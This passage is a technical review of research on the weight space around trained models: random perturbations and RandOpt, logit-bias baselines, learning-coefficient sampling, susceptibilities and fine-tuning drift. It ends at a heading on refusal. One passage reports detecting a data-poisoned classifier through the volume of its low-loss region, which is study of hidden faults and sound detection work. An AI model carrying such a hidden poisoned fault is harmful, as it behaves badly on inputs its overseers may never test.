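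A small experiment suggests that the variety among perturbed copies of a model might come from variety in its training data. Simple networks were trained to continue curves, and their weights were then randomly perturbed. After training on many kinds of curve, the perturbed copies continued a test curve in many different ways, some of them better than the original network's. After training only on straight lines, the copies barely differed. When the network had not been trained at all, none of its perturbed copies was useful.

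If noise only moved scores up or down by chance, about half the copies would match or beat the original, so the 64% reported for large models is less remarkable than it sounds. The density of copies that improve by five points is better evidence, and it also rose with model size. Discordance is also hard to interpret, because it will be close to 1 even if copies differ only through luck on particular questions, since their rankings on different tasks will then be unrelated. In small models, noise probably damages some copies on every task, which would make the rankings agree. Discordance could therefore rise with size simply because this general damage disappears.

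### How one region can look both flat and varied

Chen and colleagues found a uniform region, while Gan and Isola found a varied one. The two studies measured different things, however. Chen's plots cover scores from normal down to total failure, so a difference of two or three points is hardly visible. Gan and Isola looked for such differences across hundreds of perturbed copies and were most interested in the best ones. If 500 copies average 80% with a standard deviation of two points, a plot of typical copies looks flat, but the best copy will probably score about 86%.

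The results also depend on the task. Qwen2.5-7B already refused every harmful request in Chen's test, so no neighbour could do better. On Countdown, the three-billion-weight Qwen model solved only about 10% of the puzzles, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The growth with size may partly reflect the basin widening as models get larger. At a fixed σ of 0.005, copies of a small model land well outside its narrow basin, and nearly all are worse than the original. Copies of a large model may still be inside its basin, where they score about the same as the original and many score slightly higher. A wider basin would therefore raise the share of copies that match the original, even if none had acquired a special skill.

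Gan and Isola found that some of the gains were superficial. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to new questions by vote. RandOpt raised a three-billion-weight Qwen model's score on GSM8K to 86.7%. About 19 percentage points of that score came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in a format the marking program rejected, and about 12 points came from questions it had got wrong.

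### The same gains from a frozen model

RandOpt's success was the most striking evidence for the thicket. It raised Llama 3.1's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, and it was competitive with standard reinforcement-learning methods across many tasks. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced large gains of this kind and then examined how much of the weight noise was necessary.

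Perturbing all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, raised its Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing only one component of its first layer produced at least 85% of that gain, whichever component was chosen.

Dufour and colleagues next left the weights unchanged and added random noise to the model's logits. A logit is a number that a language model computes for each token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and the model normally favours the tokens with the highest logits. For each member of the ensemble, they drew one random bias per token and added the same biases to the logits for every word and every question. With the noise scale they used for OLMo, a draw one standard deviation above average made a token about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with an average draw. They then selected the best 50 sets of biases and combined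 the resulting answers by vote, as in RandOpt.

The table gives OLMo's accuracy in per cent. Weight noise and output biases each started from 1,000 candidates, except on Countdown, where weight noise started from 2,000. The last column is for the original model, without weight noise or selection. It answers each question 50 times, choosing its words partly at random, and the most common answer is taken as final.

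| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output biases | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
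| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Across four models, output biases beat weight noise in 13 of 15 comparisons on mathematical reasoning and came within 0.6 points in the other two. Their large lead on MATH-500 depends partly on the size of the search, since weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 candidates. In a stricter comparison, with Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 candidates for each method, the difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases. Output biases were better in three of the others and worse in three. Overall, the two methods seem to work about equally well.

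Repeated sampling alone also did well on the stronger model. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for this kind of voting on Countdown with OLMo, so part of RandOpt's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. On weaker models, selection still mattered. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 33.2% on Countdown with weight noise and 40.4% with output biases, but only 24.9% with repeated sampling. Selection can help with weight changes and output biases because they stay fixed from one question to the next, whereas ordinary sampling makes fresh random choices for every question, so a lucky run on the selection examples doesn't predict success on the next question.

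Dufour and colleagues also checked whether the selected copies were real experts. The best noisy copy of OLMo on Countdown gained 11 points on the examples used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new puzzles, the selected copies they compared averaged 69.7%, random noisy copies 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. The selected directions were no more alike than random ones. The Qwen models showed even less evidence of expertise in chemistry. In the stricter comparison, both methods ended at exactly 31.9%, the score for giving the most common answer every time.

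Their explanation is that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the logits. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation of those shifts reproduced 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's most likely token. The share fell to 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. The explanation therefore fits the smallest noise used in RandOpt much better than the noise of 0.005 that Gan and Isola used to map density and discordance.

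Image classification gave a similar result. Perturbing a vision model with 6.7 billion weights improved accuracy on the group of pictures it classified least accurately by at most one point, even after the researchers retrained the final classifying layer for each perturbed copy. Adding random biases to the class scores improved it by five or six points, and a simple formula that corrected how often the model chose each class achieved most of that gain.

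These experiments show that RandOpt's gains do not establish that experts are dense near the original weights, because a model whose weights never change can produce the same gains. They do not contradict the findings that some noisy copies score higher than the original on particular tasks and that larger models tolerate more noise. Dufour and colleagues allow that useful structure may exist near pretrained weights, and that larger models may have kinds of variation that output biases cannot imitate. Their language experiments used models with up to seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density of experts at 32 billion.

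## What does sampling the weights around a trained model measure?

Gaussian noise pushes a model's weights equally in all directions, including those that sharply raise the loss. Researchers can instead favour neighbours with low loss, so the samples spread mainly along directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss much. This approach is based on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

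### Why a Gaussian approximation fails

Classical statistics approximates the plausible parameters around a best fit with a Gaussian distribution, which is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it curves gently. This works if the loss curves upwards in every direction. In the chain network with two weights and loss (ab − 1)², the curvature at (1, 1) is 4 along the diagonal towards (2, 2) and zero at right angles to it. The Gaussian would extend infinitely along a straight line in the zero-curvature direction, but the solutions follow the curve ab = 1. The point (1.5, 0.5), for example, is on the straight line but has a loss of about 0.06.

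*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the failure in terms of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2) as ε goes to zero, and the constant of proportionality contains 1/√det(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single flat direction makes det(H) zero, so the formula divides by zero. Neural networks have many flat directions because of their symmetries and spare neurons.

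The general law is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient. If m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best loss.

Two examples with two weights show how λ works:

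- If the loss is u² + v², the weights with loss below ε form a disc with area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1, which is d/2, the largest possible value.
- If the loss is (u + v)², u can rise freely as long as v falls by the same amount. The weights with loss below ε form a strip of width √(2ε), so within any bounded neighbourhood the area is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½.

Reducing ε from 0.04 to 0.01 shrinks the disc to a quarter of its area but the strip only to half. More generally, when directions contribute separately, each adds ½ to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, ¼ if the loss rises as u⁴, and nothing if the loss doesn't change. The last two kinds of direction both have zero curvature, so you can't distinguish them by curvature alone.

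In the chain network, the learning coefficient λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), despite their very different curvatures. Rescaling the layers changes c but not λ, so λ avoids one of the main objections to flatness. But λ does not measure how large a region is. Changing the loss from u² + v² to 100(u² + v²) shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area and leaves λ at 1.

### The local posterior

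Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ from samples. They draw weight vectors w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- w* is the trained weight vector, and |w − w*| is the distance from it.
- L(w) is the average loss on n examples.
- β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. A common choice is 1/log n.
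- γ, the localisation strength, sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*.

If we ignore distance and set nβ = 1,000, a neighbour whose loss is 0.001 higher than that of w* is 37% as probable as w*, and one whose loss is 0.01 higher is about 0.005% as probable. Without the loss term, the formula describes Gaussian noise with σ = 1/√γ.

Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the usual estimator of the learning coefficient,

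λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E is the average over the local posterior. In a quadratic bowl with no localisation, each curved direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, however steep it is, because samples spread less in steeper directions. Multiplying by nβ turns this into ½ per direction.

Localisation reduces each direction's contribution to the estimate. For a quadratic bowl with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is half the sum of nβμ/(nβμ + γ) over all directions. The table gives the results for the two examples, with nβ = 1,000.

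| Loss | Curvatures | True λ | Estimate with γ = 100 | Estimate with γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| (u + v)² | 4 and 0 | ½ | 0.49 | 0.002 |

The estimates are close to the true values when localisation is weak. When it is very strong, the samples are almost pure Gaussian noise. Both estimates are then about nβ/(2γ) times the total curvature, which is 4 in each case, and they no longer measure the number of directions.

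### Sampling step by step

The standard way to draw the samples is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. If η is the step size, it works as follows:

1. Start at w*.
2. Pick a small random batch of examples, record the loss on it and compute how steeply that loss changes with each weight.
3. Multiply these slopes by nβ and add γ(w − w*), which pulls the weights back towards the trained model.
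4. Multiply the sum by η/2 and subtract the result from the weights.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation √η to every weight.
6. Return to step 2.

After many rounds, the researcher discards the early samples, averages the remaining losses, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight u and loss u², with nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and η = 0.0001. The sampler starts at u = 0, where the slope is zero, so only noise moves it, say to 0.015. The slope there is 0.03, so the scaled slope is 30, and the pull toward the starting point is 1.5. The sampler subtracts η/2 times their sum, or about 0.0016, from u, then adds fresh noise of, say, −0.005, which brings u to about 0.008. In the long run, u varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The average loss is then about 0.0005, and multiplying it by nβ gives about the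 expected ½.

Nobody has proved that this procedure samples correctly around a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss grows with distance. Even deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, violate this assumption. With N layers, their loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the slope grows too fast when there are two or more layers.

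Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where λ is known exactly. Every sampler estimated λ correctly on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain Langevin runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. A version that uses RMSProp to adapt the step for each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. Its failures were also easier to spot, because steps that were too large gave estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, whereas plain sampling could give wrong estimates that looked plausible.

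The benchmark shows that samplers can recover information about flat directions. But its networks start at exact minima and contain no attention or ReLUs, so the result may not carry over to language models. Hitchcock and Hoogland also leave open what determines which part of weight space the samplers explore in practice.

### How components respond to a shift in the data

The same samples can help show what individual parts of a model do. In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a small magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a susceptibility for neural networks, which measures how strongly one component, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the data.

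Let φ be the increase in loss when only that component's weights differ from w*. Mixing a small share h of new data into the original data changes L, and so changes the local posterior and the average of φ. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ. Nobody has to retrain the model to measure it, because

χ = −Cov(φ, L_new − L_old),

where Cov is the covariance over samples from the original posterior. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, derives a similar identity for changes in β.

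The new data can be a single token in a particular context. Suppose three samples raise φ by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on that token, relative to the average loss, by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Disturbing the component worsens this prediction more than the average one, which suggests the component helps make it. A positive value suggests the component works against the prediction. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average over all tokens before interpreting the signs.

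In a test on a transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads, the susceptibilities separated the heads of the induction circuit, which helps the model continue repeated text. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared before, the circuit helps the model predict "Art" after "Prior". In each layer, a single pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation in susceptibilities, so differences between the heads' roles were a small part of the signal.

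*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to group 780,000 tokens in context, sampled from the Pile. It found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, many of which reflect what a token does rather than which token it is. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, while different variable names after a multiplication sign share a cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable parts.

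The tokens in these clusters also stayed close together when Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights, which suggests that the clusters are not specific to one small model. When they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, and they list the difficulty of sampling in more dimensions as one possible reason.

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse, choosing a desired change in the components and solving for the change in training data that should produce it. In the three-million-weight model, weighting certain tokens more heavily made the induction circuit form sooner, and weighting them less delayed or prevented it.

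Wang and Murfet's second experiment compares two algorithms for judging sequences of brackets. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both fit the training data perfectly. In singular learning theory, if two solutions have equal loss, the one whose λ is lower by Δ is more probable by a factor of roughly n^Δ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, that factor is about 10,000. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the λ of the unwanted algorithm, and when they retrained, the proportion of models using each algorithm changed. The theory describes random draws from a posterior, and they acknowledge that applying it to ordinary training is a hypothesis. If it holds, the behaviour a model learns depends partly on the region around each solution.

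### Measuring the volume itself

The learning coefficient measures how fast a region's volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, for a region defined either by low loss or by closeness to the trained model's outputs. They pick random directions from the trained weights and search along each one for the distance r at which the loss or the difference in outputs crosses its threshold. With d weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions.

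This average is very hard to estimate because a few long directions dominate it. With a million weights, a direction only 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. A random sample almost never includes the longest directions, so the estimate is nearly always far too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using records kept by the Adam optimizer to identify them, and correct the estimate for this bias. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat a larger result as more accurate.

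For Pythia-31M, they drew the boundary at an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) from the trained model's outputs. They estimate that the model's random initialization would produce weights inside this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 12 factors of ten per weight. They don't know how close this estimate is to the true value.

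Comparing volumes between models may be more useful than knowing the absolute volume for one model. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training pictures but badly on a separate "poison" set. The second had a smaller volume, even when they measured it on pictures outside the poison set. The size of a region defined by outputs on ordinary data can therefore reflect a fault that appears on other data.

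When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold ε for Pythia-31M, the estimated volume grew roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would in a quadratic bowl. Studies of the learning coefficient find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference arises because they used outputs instead of loss, or because the Gaussian distribution of starting weights limits how much flat directions contribute to the volume.

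The search along random directions may also contribute. The loss (u + v)² rises quadratically along almost every straight line from the minimum, so r is proportional to √ε and r² to ε, which suggests a coefficient of 1 rather than the true ½. The difference is visible only along directions very close to the flat one, which a random search in millions of dimensions will almost never find.

### A test on a billion-weight model

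If the shape of the loss around a component reflects what the component does, a component that becomes more important during training should become more sensitive to changes in its weights. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026). They measured all 144 of its components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers) at all 154 released checkpoints.

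The task was to supply the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The finished model ranked the correct bracket first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among the four kinds of closing bracket, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. Ji and colleagues identified 26 components that carry out the task by switching off parts of the network and observing the effects. This method used no information about the shape of the loss.

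They then compared each component's total curvature with its causal effect. Total curvature is how steeply the model's predictions diverge from the original ones as the component's weights change. Causal effect is how much the predictions change when they set the component's output to zero. For each component, they ranked the changes in both numbers between neighbouring checkpoints and removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could explain. The correlation between what remained is a partial rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

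The median correlation between curvature and causal effect over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. When the researchers replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so curvature mostly tracked a trend shared across the model. The correlation was only 0.26 when they used the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component, so curvature did carry some information about the component itself.

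The trend is shared partly because a component's curvature depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to find out where changes in curvature came from. Later layers accounted for 44% of the change, earlier layers for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%.

A narrower measure, the curvature along the single direction that makes a component's output slightly stronger or weaker, did much better. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's causal effect. It was also specific to each component, since the correlation with the median effect was only 0.12. The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because causal effect was measured by setting the output to zero, which is a larger step in the same direction.

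They also calculated a version of the learning-coefficient estimate that roughly counts the constrained directions. Changes in this estimate had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in causal effect, but only 0.09 for the 26 components that carry out the task. A simple model shows how a component can become more important without gaining constrained directions. If the output is sθ, the trained value of θ is 1, and the loss is half the squared change in output, then the learning coefficient λ is ½ for every s above zero. But setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which grows with s.

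At the final checkpoint, an estimate from a different, slower sampler ranked components in much the same order as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Scaling the perturbations differently raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56, so the result depends partly on how distance is measured. The study also covers only one model and one main task.

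### Leaving the region or sampling only noise

Ji and colleagues also object to the way researchers usually sample. They counted a neighbour as preserving the model's predictions if, among other conditions, its outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.02 nats, its loss by at most 0.1 and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. They ran Langevin sampling on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, running each setting twice.

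| Setting | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Runs ending inside the region | Loss of the full model (originally 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak localisation, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard, γ = 100, nβ = 636 | 2.96 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Strong localisation, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the model ends up barely better than one that gives every token the same probability, which would have a loss of 10.8. In the second row, the loss is lower than at the start because the sampler has in effect fine-tuned the model on the test batch. Most of the estimates of λ at this setting were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. This can happen when w* is not a minimum of the loss that the sampler uses. In the third row, the samples stay where predictions are preserved, but only because the pull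 towards w* is much stronger than the effect of the loss. The samples are therefore Gaussian noise, as in the last column of the earlier table of estimates.

These runs lasted only 160 steps and used plain Langevin sampling, not the RMSProp version that did best in the benchmark. A better sampler would probably give more stable results, but it could not fully solve the problem. With γ = 100, the posterior itself spreads each weight by 0.1 in directions where the loss is flat, more than twice the 0.04 that noise adds in 160 steps. Also, since λ̂ is nβ times the average increase in loss, samples whose loss rises by at most 0.1 cannot give an estimate above 64 when nβ is 636. An attention head in this model has about 2.1 million weights, so its λ could in principle be as high as a million.

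Ji and colleagues address this by replacing the loss with the divergence from the trained model's own outputs, which is always lowest at w*, and rejecting samples that fall outside the region. When they moved weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, curvature alone predicted the average divergence to within 0.04%. At 20%, the error was still only about 2.5%, even though many samples had left the region.

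### Region or curvature?

The learning coefficient is in principle a property of a region, because it measures how the volume of good weights shrinks and can detect differences that curvature misses. In practice, a sampler's estimate depends mainly on how far its samples travel. Close to Pythia-1B's weights, where predictions stay the same, the estimate almost entirely reflects curvature at a point. It also never settled on a single λ, but kept growing as Ji and colleagues raised nβ and more of the weakly curved directions began to contribute.

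Samples further from the trained weights do measure a region, but it includes models with very different predictions. These samples can still carry useful information. In Pythia-1B, the estimate from distant samples correlated with how clearly the model's internal activity encoded the distance to the last unclosed bracket (partial correlation 0.46), while none of the close-range measures did. The correlation held for overall levels but was almost zero (0.02) for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The clusters and circuits found through susceptibilities are further evidence that these samples reflect how a model works.

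An estimate of λ is therefore hard to interpret without γ, nβ, the step size, the number of steps and the average loss of the samples. Even then, it describes only how tightly the data constrain the weights. Finding out whether the sampled models still refuse a dangerous request, for example, would require testing those models directly.

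## How far does fine-tuning move a model, and which behaviours survive?

Researchers use noise and posterior sampling to explore the weights around a trained model, but most released models move away from their original weights because developers fine-tune them, updating the weights along the gradients of a new loss. Fine-tuning drift is the resulting change in weights and behaviour. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give completely conflicting results for the same model.

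### Measuring drift

Relative distance is the length of the change in weights divided by the length of the original weight vector. If fine-tuning turns the weights (3, 4), which have length 5, into (3.3, 4.4), the change has length 0.5 and the relative distance is 10%.

Fine-tuning adds a matrix ΔW to a weight matrix W. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. LoRA keeps this rank low by writing ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update takes 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A low-rank change can still be large, because multiplying ΔW by 100 leaves its rank the same.

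Output divergence compares the models' predictions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.5 afterwards, the divergence on that choice is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The result depends on the inputs used, because an average can hide changes on rare requests, as it does for the loss.

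A long move in weight space can change a model's outputs less than a short one. In the chain network, moving the weights from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) covers a distance of about 9 and changes no output, while moving them 0.1, from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2), doubles every positive output.

Large models behave the same way. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden neurons in one block of a small Qwen2.5 model. The block's output stayed the same apart from rounding, but its feed-forward weights became almost perpendicular to their old values, a relative distance of about 141%. By comparison, instruction tuning moves a typical model's weights by a few per cent but changes how it answers almost everything.

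Output divergence also seems to predict forgetting better than weight distance does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. When both methods reached equal skill on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged older skills less. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, consistently matched the damage, while the size, sparsity and rank of the weight change did not. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for language models.

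In the image experiment, the researchers could work out which correct labels would keep the divergence lowest. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the method of training mattered less than the outputs it led to. The relationship between divergence and forgetting may be looser in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, so their law may not hold for refusals.

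### How far released models have moved

Wang compared base models with the versions their developers released after further training. The table gives the relative distance, averaged over the matrices in each transformer block and then over the blocks.

| Base model | Released version | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 1.5% |
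| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction-tuned | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Instruction-tuned | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder, after much more training on code | 83% |

Another table in the paper gives 1.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so the smallest figure is uncertain. The differences between families also reflect different data and training methods, whose effects Wang could not separate.

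Instruction tuning changed nearly every matrix, and in many directions. Low-rank factors would need about 1.2 times as many numbers as the blocks themselves to reproduce the updates of three Qwen2.5 models to within 5%. LoRA updates can be much smaller as well as lower in rank. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 16 steps of full fine-tuning moved a Qwen model with half a billion weights about 1,400 times as far as 16 steps of LoRA.

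These distances are a poor guide to changes in ability. When Wang replaced all the transformer blocks of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 with those of its base model, the tuned model's score on hard science questions fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. The same swap in Llama-3.1-8B, whose blocks had moved several times as far, lowered the score only from 51.7% to 50.0%.

Wang also measured the loss on encyclopaedia text along the straight line from instruction-tuned to base weights. For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss fell steadily towards the base end, by less than 0.1 nats, so there was no barrier. For two Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A working base model would not have so high a loss. Wang seems to have moved only the transformer blocks, so much of the rise probably comes from combining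 the base model's blocks with the specialised model's input and output layers. Still, the large distances suggest that sharing a base model doesn't keep two models close if one trains for long enough.

Behaviour can also change quickly at first and then slowly. *LLM DNA* (2025) computes a fingerprint of each model from its outputs. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics problems moved this fingerprint by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by 0.80.

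### Models trained on similar data lie together

Fine-tuning moves models in directions that depend on the data. Gueta and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning copies of RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 120 million weights, on 12 text-classification datasets, using 20 random seeds for each. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights and grouped the resulting changes by the angles between them, without using the dataset names. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. In another experiment, they used several datasets for each of three kinds of task (judging whether one sentence follows from another, identifying topics and recognising sentiment). The groups matched the kind of task with 90% accuracy.

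Varying the amount of data from 200 to 3,000 examples did not break up the clusters, so the kind of data determined the direction. Grouping the models by plain distance gave no clear clusters, perhaps because longer training lengthens the weight vector whatever the data. The clusters also depended on the models starting from the same pretrained model.

Gueta and colleagues found models between fine-tuned ones that matched or beat the originals, whether the originals had been trained on the same dataset, the same kind of task or varied language tasks. But the researchers trained a new final layer at each point before testing. Their result therefore shows that the rest of the network still held useful information throughout the region, but not that every point would give good answers without a new final layer.

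More recently, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, tested whole behaviours in larger models, using 18 language models with up to 27 billion weights. The researchers trained nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format, from three seeds each. For this test, they left the original weights alone and learned one vector per layer, which they added to the network's internal activity. They measured five points on the straight line between two trained solutions, and the worst point kept a median of 99% of the gain from training.

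Around each solution, at least 90% of the gain remained when the researchers scaled the learned vectors by factors from 0.80 to 1.34, or rotated them by up to 34 degrees. When they rotated the vectors towards those for a different trait, the limit was only 13 degrees. A behaviour can therefore have a connected region of its own and still weaken after a small rotation towards another behaviour.

### One shift for every input

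Gröger and colleagues also examined what LoRA adds to a model. At each adapted matrix, LoRA adds ΔW·z(x), where z(x) is the internal activity that reaches the matrix when the input is x. If μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then

ΔW·z(x) = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z(x) − μ).

The term ΔW·μ is the same for every input, while the other term varies with the input. For example, if LoRA adds (5, 1) for one input and (5, −1) for another, the shared part is (5, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared part then accounts for 25/26, or about 96%, of the average squared length.

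On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the researchers replaced LoRA's whole contribution with this constant vector for each matrix. On average, the models kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. When they instead removed the shared part and kept only the part that varies, the models kept 61% of the gain. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75%. So a constant shift is enough to produce most of the gain on these tasks, but the rest of the update can also produce most of it.

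The shared part was more important for changes in manner, such as a persona or an output language. On these traits, the models kept 88% of the gain with the shared part alone and 33% without it. The low rank of LoRA does not explain this, because updates trained with no limit on rank had an even larger shared part (95% of the squared length, compared with 90% for LoRA). With those updates, however, the shared part alone kept less of the gain on traits (69%).

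### Creating a behaviour or selecting one

If constant vectors, which are the same for every input, are enough to produce a skill, then any difference in how the model treats different inputs must come from the original network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the skill and that fine-tuning selects it. As further evidence, they trained the constant vectors directly. Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6% with this method, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the constant vectors contained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

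Selection cannot explain one of their own results. They taught the models arbitrary rules, including a table that paired words at random. No pretrained model could already contain this table, yet constant vectors learned it as well as LoRA did. A constant vector can therefore store new information, so its success alone does not show that a behaviour was already present. Gröger and colleagues also require the gain to extend to inputs absent from training. This rules out a memorised table, but a model might still meet the requirement by learning a new general rule.

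The researchers got better evidence by repeating their experiments on checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B. After nine billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but constant vectors worked for only seven or eight. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. Fine-tuning apparently had to build much of the ability at the early checkpoint but could switch it on at the later one. Whether fine-tuning creates or selects a behaviour can therefore depend on what the base model has already learned.

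Some traits of the base model survive a change of fine-tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination.

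The resulting patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had trained on two shared datasets gave similar results. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment does not show that the pretraining text caused the biases. A pattern can survive when individual biases change. For example, one measure of how OLMo's beliefs affected its judgement of logical arguments went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 after.

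### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

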